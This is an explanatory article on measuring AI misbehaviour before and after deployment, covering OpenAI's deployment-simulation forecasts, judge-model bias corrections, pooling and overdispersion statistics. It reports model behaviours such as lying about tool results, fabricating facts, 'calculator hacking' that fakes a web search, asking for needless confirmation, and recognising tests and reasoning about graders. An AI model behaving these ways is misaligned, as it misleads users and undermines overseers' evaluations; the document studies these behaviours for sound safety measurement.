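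A judge model then checked each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After release, OpenAI applied the same judge to real conversations with the new model.

Random sampling from real traffic needs no weights, because each kind of use appears in its actual share. But the forecasts describe only the traffic that OpenAI sampled. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the API, the Codex coding product, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

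The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before release. It made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

Williams and colleagues first tested whether their simulation predicts which kinds of misbehaviour will become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult conversations. Among categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult conversations did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right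 in 20 and the difficult conversations in 16.

The 92% is based on only 13 cases. In five of them, the simulation was right and the difficult conversations were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Three of those five were in the extremism category, where the difficult conversations had produced no violations from any model and so couldn't show a change. That is a weakness of the old test, but it means one category accounts for much of the gap between the two methods.

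Across 60 pairs of category and model, the method's forecasts of the rates themselves had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast will correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

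The study's crude forecast was that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4 but was no better overall (p = 0.66). Correlations calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates are 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. Both have a median error of about 1.5. The table shows some of the largest hits and misses.

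| Misbehaviour, cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This comparison favors the simulation somewhat, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before release which categories will change. Still, the simulation predicted the tripling in lies about tools almost exactly, which no forecast based on the previous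 model could have done. A developer should probably investigate when the simulation predicts a large change and otherwise expect the old rate to continue.

The simulation also beat rates estimated from the difficult conversations in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues corrected an error in that baseline and a mistyped figure in the other baseline. Both errors had favoured the simulation, and they no longer describe this result as a confirmed prediction.

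### Environment errors and prefix errors

The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Its rate was forecast to fall steeply but tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any difference came from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. They then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment. Differences in this comparison came from changes in the users' messages and the earlier replies.

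The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that differed from the software serving real users, and has since replaced it. Engineering may be able to remove most of the error, but the evidence comes from one model's release. In April, the GPT-5.5 card still reported "significant biases" in some estimates from this method.

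Williams and colleagues had also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in GPT-5.4 at a rate above 0.00286%. Finding no cases in 100,000 conversations would give a similar limit, 0.003%, but they had 700,000 conversations. Their threshold is higher than that sample would otherwise allow because they assumed that their search would reliably notice a new kind only after ten occurrences, and they accepted a 5% chance of missing any of ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, each kind needs an expected count of 20 cases, and 20/700,000 is 0.00286%. They found no new kind. They also report that the method would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, which introduced it, but this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

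### Recent traffic or a longer record

The study drew its prefixes from long stretches of past traffic, which cover more kinds of use and smooth out seasonal changes. Williams and colleagues later concluded that recent traffic might have been better. In the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. The change of model mattered more in the quarter of categories with the largest variation. Some of the weekly variation came from updates to the model's hidden instructions during a deployment rather than from users.

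Some of the weekly variation is probably chance. About 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations over seven and a half weeks works out to about 27,000 a week. A category with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would average fewer than three cases a week, and its weekly rate could easily double with no change in the users or the model.

The better window depends on how common the misbehaviour is. Suppose the company halves the weight of its traffic for each week it goes back, so that eight weeks of data have the effective sample size of three. For a behaviour with 1,000 cases in eight weeks, the standard error rises from 3% of the rate to 5%, a small increase compared with the drift error it removes, which could be 50%. For a behaviour with 10 cases, the standard error rises from 32% to 52%, so the weighting adds about as much error as it removes. A developer with OpenAI's traffic can avoid this tradeoff by drawing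 its whole sample from the last week or two, although it then loses the wider coverage.

### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so recognisable tests can underestimate how often it misbehaves in deployment. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled as evaluations 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated conversations, and 98.9% to 100% of conversations from conventional tests, which it often identified by exam-style questions or a required file name. The real conversations it mislabelled were mostly from users trying out the model or pasting in schoolwork.

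The model's private reasoning showed a similar gap. The model mentioned being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests. It reasoned about how somebody would check or grade it in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% of the test samples. Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three measures.

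The comparison used GPT-5.2 on prefixes from its own deployment. A new model continuing a conversation partly written by its predecessor might find more clues, but the study did not report these rates for that case.

### Agent work and public data

In the worked example, agent work produced more than half of the misbehaviour. It is also the hardest context to simulate, because an agent reads and changes files, calls other services and depends on what they return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm that the evaluation is supposed to predict.

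Many developers replace the tools with imitations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents with simulated customers before release. Tools that would change an account instead return made-up responses in the right format. Running 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes and has exposed failed tool calls, but it doesn't test the real systems' behaviour, delays or side effects.

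Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tool responses in about 120,000 coding-agent sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A judge that was guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. They tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might be better at spotting the simulated sessions. More reassuringly, when they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones.

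Outside evaluators have no access to such records. Sheahan and Carroll tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of them with five newer OpenAI models. The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual rates, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Williams and colleagues compared the two sources on three models and found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent traffic. Forecasts from WildChat also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

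Those results are surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old, and they suggest that the age of the traffic matters less for ordinary chat than one might fear. An outside tester could use WildChat to find out roughly which failures are common, but not to show that a rate had risen by half.

It is much weaker for agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. In the six categories most closely tied to agent work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Reweighting can't fix this, because WildChat has almost no agent sessions to give more weight to.

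## Pooling results across contexts, and when an average misleads

Weighting by traffic requires estimating a misbehaviour rate for every context, and small contexts provide little data. Suppose the company divides its traffic more finely, into 20 contexts such as travel booking, spreadsheet work and code review, and grades 100 conversations from each. The readings average 1%, but in travel booking the judge finds four cases of misbehaviour, a reading of 4%.

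### Three estimates for one small context

The company could use 4% as its estimate for that context, or assume that all 20 contexts share one rate and use 1%. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009), a statistics paper, calls these extremes no pooling and complete pooling. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates each context's rate from its own data and the other contexts' data. If most contexts have rates near 1%, a true rate of 4% in one of them is less likely than its own 100 conversations suggest.

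*What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?* (2020) traces the idea to Laplace and Gauss, and notes that animal breeders were using it by 1959 and survey statisticians by 1979.

Let s² be the sampling variance of a context's reading, and let τ² be the variance of the contexts' true rates around their mean. The pooled estimate gives weight w to the context's own reading and 1 − w to the mean. The reading misses the true rate by an error with variance s², and the mean misses it by an error with variance τ². If the two errors are independent, the error variance of the pooled estimate is

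w²s² + (1 − w)²τ²

This is smallest when

w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, so τ² is 1 squared point. For a reading of 4% from 100 conversations, s² is 0.04 × 0.96/100, or 3.84 squared points. The weight on the reading is 1/(1 + 3.84) = 0.21, and the pooled estimate is 0.21 × 4% + 0.79 × 1%, or about 1.6%.

That figure is probably too low. The calculation takes s² from the reading itself, so it treats high readings as noisy. If a context shows no cases, s² is zero, the weight is 1, and the pooled estimate is 0%. But a context with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of showing no cases in 100 conversations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the bell curve work for benchmarks with thousands of items but not for small ones.

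A better method for rare events works with the counts and uses a beta distribution to describe the rates, which lie between 0 and 1. This has the same effect as adding imaginary earlier conversations to the data. With a mean m of 1% and a standard deviation τ of 1 percentage point, it adds m(1 − m)/τ² − 1 = 98 conversations, including 0.98 cases. The estimate for travel booking is then (0.98 + 4)/(98 + 100), or 2.5%, and a context with no cases in 100 conversations gets 0.5%. With more data, the two methods converge.

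| Conversations graded | Own reading | Pooled with the simple weight | Pooled with the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 3.9% | 4.0% |

The company can estimate τ² by the same subtraction that gave the occasion variance. If the 20 readings have a variance of 2 squared points and sampling accounts for 1, the remaining 1 comes from real differences between contexts. This estimate is rough even with 20 contexts. If the readings follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.4 to 1.8 points. Across that range, the beta estimate for travel booking goes from 1.4% to 3.3%. With three contexts, the company would be mostly guessing how far to pool.

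### The average context and the next one

Medical researchers use the same reasoning when they combine clinical trials. Random-effects meta-analysis lets each trial have its own true effect and weights it by 1/(τ² + s²). If all contexts shared one rate, a context with 10,000 graded conversations would get 100 times the weight of one with 100. When τ² is 1, it gets only about twice the weight, because it is still only one context. These weights are suitable for estimating the rate in a typical context, but estimating the rate users encounter still requires weighting contexts by traffic.

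The analysis produces one interval for the average rate across contexts and another for the rate in a new context, and readers easily confuse them. The standard error of the mean over the company's 20 contexts is √((1 + 1)/20), or 0.32 points, so the interval for the average is about 0.3% to 1.7%. The rate in an untested context could be anywhere from almost zero to 3.7%, and about one new context in 20 would have a rate above 3%. Grading ten times as many conversations in the same 20 contexts would narrow the first interval to about 0.5% to 1.5% but barely change the second, because the second reflects real differences between contexts.

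On multilingual leaderboards, differences between languages can be far larger than the noise. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four models on question answering in several languages. The models' scores had standard deviations of 5 to 12 points between languages but only 0.7 to 1.5 points, on average, between repeated measurements in one language.

They also re-analysed six models that tag names in text, using 61 datasets in 51 languages. With the datasets fixed, 13 of the 15 differences between pairs of models were more than two standard errors from zero. When they drew ten datasets at a time, to imitate someone who uses a model on a smaller set of tasks, only 8 were. Their method resamples scores and datasets and does no partial pooling, so it widens the interval for the average without improving the estimate for any single language.

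What an interval covers depends on which levels evaluators resample. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a method for agents that operate ordinary apps. The method calculates a success rate for each app, then resamples the scenarios, settings and runs within each app. It does not resample the apps, so its interval applies only to the tested apps.

### When runs vary more than coin flips

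Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its attempts overall. If every attempt were an independent coin flip, ten attempts at one task would give five successes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. In practice, agents often succeed at all ten or none. This variation beyond what independent flips would produce is called overdispersion.

The beta-binomial model allows for this. Each task gets its own success rate from a beta distribution with mean m, and the runs are coin flips at that rate. A concentration parameter, κ, sets how similar the tasks are. For n runs of one task,

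Var(successes) = n·m(1 − m) × [1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)]

When κ is very large, all tasks have nearly the same rate and the bracket is close to 1, as in the coin-flip case. When κ is 1 and n is 10, the bracket is 5.5, and the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 3.7. Ten runs of one task then give about as much information about the agent's average as 1.8 independent runs.

The correlation between two runs of the same task is 1/(κ + 1). Zhou and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.74 on programming problems, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.35. They also show that the fitted model predicts how much retries help. With a mean success rate of 50% and κ at 1, an agent that tries a task five times has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 97% if the attempts were independent. Failures can also cluster by task, so an agent that misbehaves in 10% of its runs may be misbehaving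 almost every time on a tenth of its tasks.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured the consequences for two benchmarks, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and Toolathlon (agents that use tools). They started from a Rasch model, in which an agent's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and added κ to allow for overdispersion, which markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. Plain averages are therefore good enough for ranking agents, but the usual intervals are too narrow to rely on when judging whether two neighbouring agents really differ.

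*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in security work. Ten models searched source code for 95 known vulnerabilities, four times each with a generated briefing and four times without, for 7,600 runs. The beta-binomial model predicted held-out results much better than the coin-flip model, by 155 units on a logarithmic scale with a standard error of 21. In the paper's formula, a small κ makes runs of the same task agree more than coin flips would, which matches the results, although the paper describes a small κ as meaning that they agree less.

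Buran and Čadek co-wrote the paper with 24 others, and both studies come from AISLE, a company that sells vulnerability detection, so independent confirmation would help. The statistical model also can't show why runs agree. An AI model may have a blind spot for one vulnerability that ability minus difficulty does not capture, or all four runs may have hit the same server fault.

Allowing for overdispersion does not guarantee a correct interval. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used repeated judgments, without human labels, to estimate how often a model judge approves wrong answers. Coin-flip intervals contained the rate calculated from human labels in none of 42 settings. Beta-binomial intervals contained it in 19 of 21 settings on one dataset but in only 12 of 21 on a harder one. On the first dataset, they were about 12 times as wide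 as the coin-flip intervals.

### What hierarchical models added

A hierarchical model estimates all the groups and the spread between them together, so it partially pools the results automatically. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a software package from the UK AI Security Institute that fits such models to evaluation results. The models are Bayesian, so the evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values, and updates it with the data.

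Their first example combines two kinds of test for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is about 66%, midway between the two scores, with an interval that includes both. The wide interval is a useful warning, but the midpoint is no better a summary than the 78% average. Claude didn't score 66% on either kind of question, and adding a third kind would change the estimate.

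Priors matter when groups have few questions. In this example, Luettgau and colleagues' prior puts the expected spread between domains at about 0.1 in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), but 47% and 84% are 1.8 apart on that scale. With thousands of questions, the data outweigh the prior. If the spread were 0.1, the pooled estimate for a group with 20 questions and an accuracy near 50% would give only about 5% of the weight to the group's own reading. An evaluator with few groups should try several priors and report how much the estimates change.

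In the second example, which compares Claude with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, ordinary tests and the hierarchical model found similar differences. The hierarchical model's main advantages were wider intervals and a single fit in place of several separate tests. The paper also proposes treating two models as performing equally if one's interval lies inside the other's. That rule is unsafe because a model tested on very few questions has an interval wide enough to contain almost any other.

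The benefits should be larger for agents, since each run is expensive and data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for agents, with ten repeats per task. Most tasks had a success rate of 0 or 1, and the beta-binomial version fitted better than the coin-flip version. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. This doesn't show that they were more accurate, because a strong prior also keeps estimates stable.

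For multilingual tests, *DEPART* (2026) used a hierarchical Bayesian model to divide the differences between languages into the effect of the language itself, its interaction with the model and its interaction with the benchmark. An evaluator can then tell a language that is hard for every model from one that a particular model handles badly. The paper also grouped languages by available resources, and every model's scores rose steadily from the lowest-resource group to the highest.

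If languages with few resources reliably score lower, pulling their scores towards the average of all languages makes the model look better in those languages than it is. The evaluator should instead pull each score towards the mean for that language's own class. Likewise, the company should pool its agent contexts with each other and not with chat, because it already knows that the misbehaviour rate is much higher in agent work.

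### The search for a bad context

The highest reading from many contexts is usually higher than that context's true rate. If all 20 of the company's contexts had a true rate of exactly 1%, the highest of the 20 readings would still average 3.2%, and at least one reading would be 4% or more 31% of the time.

*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models send requests to the right department, has 322 items across 12 languages. Its leaderboard lists one low-scoring language beside each model's average. For one model, that language is Hindi, at 56% against an average of 77.7%. If the items are spread evenly, each language has about 27, and a model that was equally accurate in every language would still score 56% or less in its worst language about one time in ten. Hindi is probably harder for that model, but the true gap is likely to be smaller than 22 points.

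Partial pooling corrects for this by pulling extreme readings towards the mean. According to the 2009 paper, it tends to reduce the number of statistically significant differences. But pulling readings in can also hide a context that really is dangerous. Suppose the company investigates any context whose rate seems to exceed 3%. The table compares three rules, with 100 conversations per context.

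| Rule for investigating a context | Cases needed | Chance of catching a context with a true rate of 4% | Chance of at least one false alarm if all 20 contexts are at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reading exceeds 3% | 4 | 57% | 31% |
| Its pooled estimate exceeds 3% | 5 | 37% | 7% |
| The pooled model gives at least a 10% chance that the rate exceeds 3% | 3 | 77% | 81% |

The pooled estimate is the best single guess for each context, but it is a poor basis for deciding when to investigate if missing a dangerous context is worse than investigating a safe one. The last rule uses the same model but requires less certainty before the company investigates. For travel booking, with four cases, there is about a 29% chance that the true rate exceeds 3%, so the company would investigate even though its best estimate is 2.5%.

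False alarms do little harm if an investigation only means grading another 500 conversations from that context. The company should estimate the rate from the new conversations alone, because it chose the context for its high first reading. If the true rate is 4%, the new reading would have an interval of about ±1.7 points, narrow enough to distinguish it from 1%.

### When changes cancel

Suppose an update lowers the company's agent misbehaviour from 4% to 3% and raises coding misbehaviour from 0.5% to 0.83%. With the traffic shares used earlier, the overall rate stays at 0.36%. The average is correct, but from it the company would conclude that the update had done nothing.

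Luettgau and colleagues' GAIA results include a mild case of a misleading average. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks, but it helped o1 only on easy and medium ones. Somebody running o1 on hard tasks who relied on the average effect would pay for extra reasoning that brings no clear benefit.

To find such cases, the company can calculate the change in each context and apply the same subtraction to the changes. If the remaining spread is large compared with the average change, or if noise can't explain why some changes are positive and others negative, it should report each context's change separately.

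The method of averaging can change which of two models ranks higher. Sälevä and colleagues ranked four question-answering models 1,000 times with simulated noise. Gemma 2 9B and Clarus 7B finished in one order 75.5% of the time with the ordinary mean, but only 5.1% of the time with the geometric mean, which falls more sharply when a few scores are low. Gemma's scores varied much less between languages, which probably explains the reversal.

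Which number to report depends on who will use it. The traffic-weighted mean is right for predicting how many cases users will encounter. A customer with one use needs the rate for that use or, if nobody has tested it, the range for a new context. In HoF-Bench, the median model found 81% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript code, 63% in PHP and 31% in C after four passes, so an overall figure would mislead a customer whose code is all in C.

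The company should report the worst context first when a single failure could do serious harm, when a limit applies to each context separately, or when people who want to misuse the assistant can choose where to try. It should give the rate from a fresh sample of that context and state how many contexts it searched to find the worst one.

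## Errors that repetition does not remove

Averaging readings from more conversations, contexts and dates reduces random error, which differs from one reading to the next. It does not reduce systematic error, or bias, which pushes every reading in the same direction. The interval around the estimate can therefore become narrow and still be centered on the wrong value.

### A narrow interval around a wrong value

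Suppose the company's assistant refuses 90% of harmful requests. The judge correctly labels 95% of the refusals but also labels 10% of the compliant answers as refusals, perhaps because they open with a warning. The expected reading is 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 10% = 86.5%.

After one Monday, the 95% interval runs from about 81.8% to 91.2% and includes the true rate. After 12 Mondays, it runs from 85.1% to 87.9% and excludes the true rate. The typical total error, √(bias² + SE²), falls from 4.3 points to 3.6 with twelve times the data, and it cannot fall below the bias of 3.5 points.

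In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. With 1,000 answers per test, the ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy. The two kinds of mistake cancelled only when the true accuracy was near 75%. The judge's score was too high below that point and too low above it.

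Averaging several judges can still leave score levels unreliable. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment. Some models consistently scored higher than others, and these differences made up 33% of the variance. By the usual standard of 0.8, the average of all seven ranked the transcripts reliably on ten measures but gave reliable score levels, which the company needs, on only five.

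### A bias that stays and a bias that moves

A constant bias does little harm if the company only wants to know whether its assistant is getting worse. If the judge always scored three points too low, the error would cancel when the company subtracted one Monday's score from another's.

A judge that makes mistakes in both directions also makes changes look smaller than they are. The company's judge correctly flags 95% of refusals (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of other answers unflagged (its specificity). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such a judge multiplies every true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure of judge quality called Youden's J. The company's judge has a J of 0.85, so a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 80% appears as a fall from 86.5% to 78%, which is 15% too small.

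If the provider then updates the judge and its sensitivity drops to 90%, the expected reading falls from 86.5% to 82%. The assistant hasn't changed, but the company's chart looks just as it would after a real decline.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell changes in the judge from changes in the product. The evaluator sets aside a fixed group of human-labelled answers, called anchors, and the current judge regrades them one at a time while it grades new answers. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge has changed. Li attributes the change to the judge if the anchor scores trigger an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards. In tests where the judge was silently switched from one Gemini version to another, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. It also caught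 a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120 runs.

The evaluator has to regrade anchors often enough for the alarm to come in time. If the product and the judge change together, the rule attributes the alarm to the judge alone, so the company should regrade recent answers with a trusted judge before dismissing the alarm. The saved answers that the judge regrades every Monday can serve as anchors once people have labelled them, and the labels would also show whether a change made the judge more accurate.

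A judge's bias can also change when the model it grades changes. Fiedler had two judge models grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known correct answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's (a J of zero means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth). A new version of the company's assistant may also phrase its refusals in a way the judge handles better or worse, so a before-and-after comparison is least reliable when the model has just changed.

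Prompt formats can favour one model in the same way. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compared two small models on 2,365 science questions. Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B with no solved examples in the prompt and 16.6 points ahead with two. Averaging the two formats puts Qwen 6.4 points ahead, which doesn't match the result in either format.

### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

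If the company knows its judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. The judge flags most of the real cases and a few of the others:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

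Suppose the company's misbehaviour judge has a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 90%, and it flags 1.1% of conversations. The true rate is then (0.011 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001/0.89, or 0.11%, and about nine in ten flags are false alarms. If the specificity is 98.9%, false alarms explain all the flags and the estimated true rate is zero.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate, sensitivity 90% | Estimated true rate, sensitivity 70% |
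|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.22% | 1.57% |
| 99.5% | 0.67% | 0.86% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| 98.9% | 0% | 0% |

For rare events, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) found the same for estimates of how common a rare condition is. The company would need a very large sample to measure specificity precisely enough. If people label 1,000 harmless conversations and the judge wrongly flags ten, the 95% interval for specificity is roughly 98.4% to 99.6%, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%. Reducing the standard error of the specificity to 0.05 percentage points would take about 40,000 labels.

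Checking the judge's flags is easier than finding the cases it missed. Out of 100,000 conversations, the judge flags 1,100, and reviewers who checked them all would find that about 100 are real. The rate of misbehaviour is therefore at least 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. If reviewers also read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found no misbehaviour, the missed cases could still amount to 0.1% of traffic, which would double the estimate.

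*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles an LLM judge's labelling errors in its daily estimates of how often users see content that breaks its rules. When one view in 1,000 is a real violation, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Pinterest publishes the uncorrected rate until false positives make up about a tenth of it, or until the gap between the judge and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the system should detect. It estimates the judge's error rates from content sampled the same way as the main data, because the judge may do worse on content that gets many views. Since errors in rare categories mostly push the rate up, Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect until the judge has relabelled the same sample and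 experts have checked the most influential cases.

The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for every item. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On the 164 pairs that people had labelled, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The paper's intervals include the uncertainty in both figures, and it lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. The specificity estimate is based on three mistakes in 94 pairs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. That range is narrow enough for estimating how often a common feature occurs, but too wide for a feature that occurs in 1% of cases.

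When the judge misses most cases, the correction has few detected cases to use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a deployed judge that caught only about a fifth of the failures of customer-transaction agents. If such a judge flags nothing, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is. The rule that no cases in n conversations puts the rate below 3/n also needs adjusting, because it assumes that the judge catches every case. At a sensitivity of 20%, 100,000 conversations without a flag give an upper bound of 0.015%, not 0.003%. The paper also argues that any rate above zero from such a judge must be too low, but that holds only if false alarms are rare. If the judge flags 10% of conversations and its specificity is 90%, the corrected estimate is zero.

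### What a small human-labelled sample adds

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many judge verdicts and doesn't need the judge's error rates. People label a random sample of the answers, and the judge grades both that sample and all the rest:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

The judge's bias affects both of its rates equally, so it cancels in the brackets, leaving a correction for chance differences between the labelled sample and the full set. The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. For a poor judge, this λ is close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

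Suppose the company's judge has graded all 2,400 answers from the 12 Mondays and reviewers label a random sample of 200 of them. The best λ is then about 0.65. The table also shows each method's average estimate if the true refusal rate later fell from 90% to 80% and the company kept using the old labels.

| Method | Standard error at first (points) | Estimate after the fall to 80%, with old labels |
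|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.7 | 78.0% |
| 200 human labels alone | 2.1 | 90.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 2.1 | 80.0% |
| PPI++ | 1.5 | 84.4% |

The judge alone has the smallest standard error but is biased in both periods. The Rogan–Gladen formula removes the bias, but it estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the same 200 labels and is no more precise than the labels alone. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where using the labels directly on the answers would have given a smaller variance than the correction for all seven judge models. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to give the smaller variance.

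With fresh labels, PPI++ is the best of the four methods. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reached the same conclusion for yes-or-no verdicts. With old labels, PPI++ misses almost half of the fall because it still starts from a human rate of 90%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it stays unbiased when the true rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

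In Fiedler's biology test, where the error rates did change, using one shared set for both models turned Gemma's real lead of 4.8 points into an estimated deficit of 33 points (95% interval −49 to −19). PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval also excluded the true value. Fiedler advises evaluators to report J for each model and weaken their claims when it is low or differs between models.

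The company should have people label a new random sample of answers whenever the assistant changes. If only the judge changes, the new judge can regrade the answers that people have already labelled. All of these methods treat the human verdict as correct, so they can't correct a mistake that reviewers share with the judge.

### When the scale changes

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR has changed how it calculates this figure, and some of the changes shifted the results enough to matter in year-to-year comparisons.

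In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different testing software and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models.

| Model | Old scale (minutes) | New scale (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
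| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
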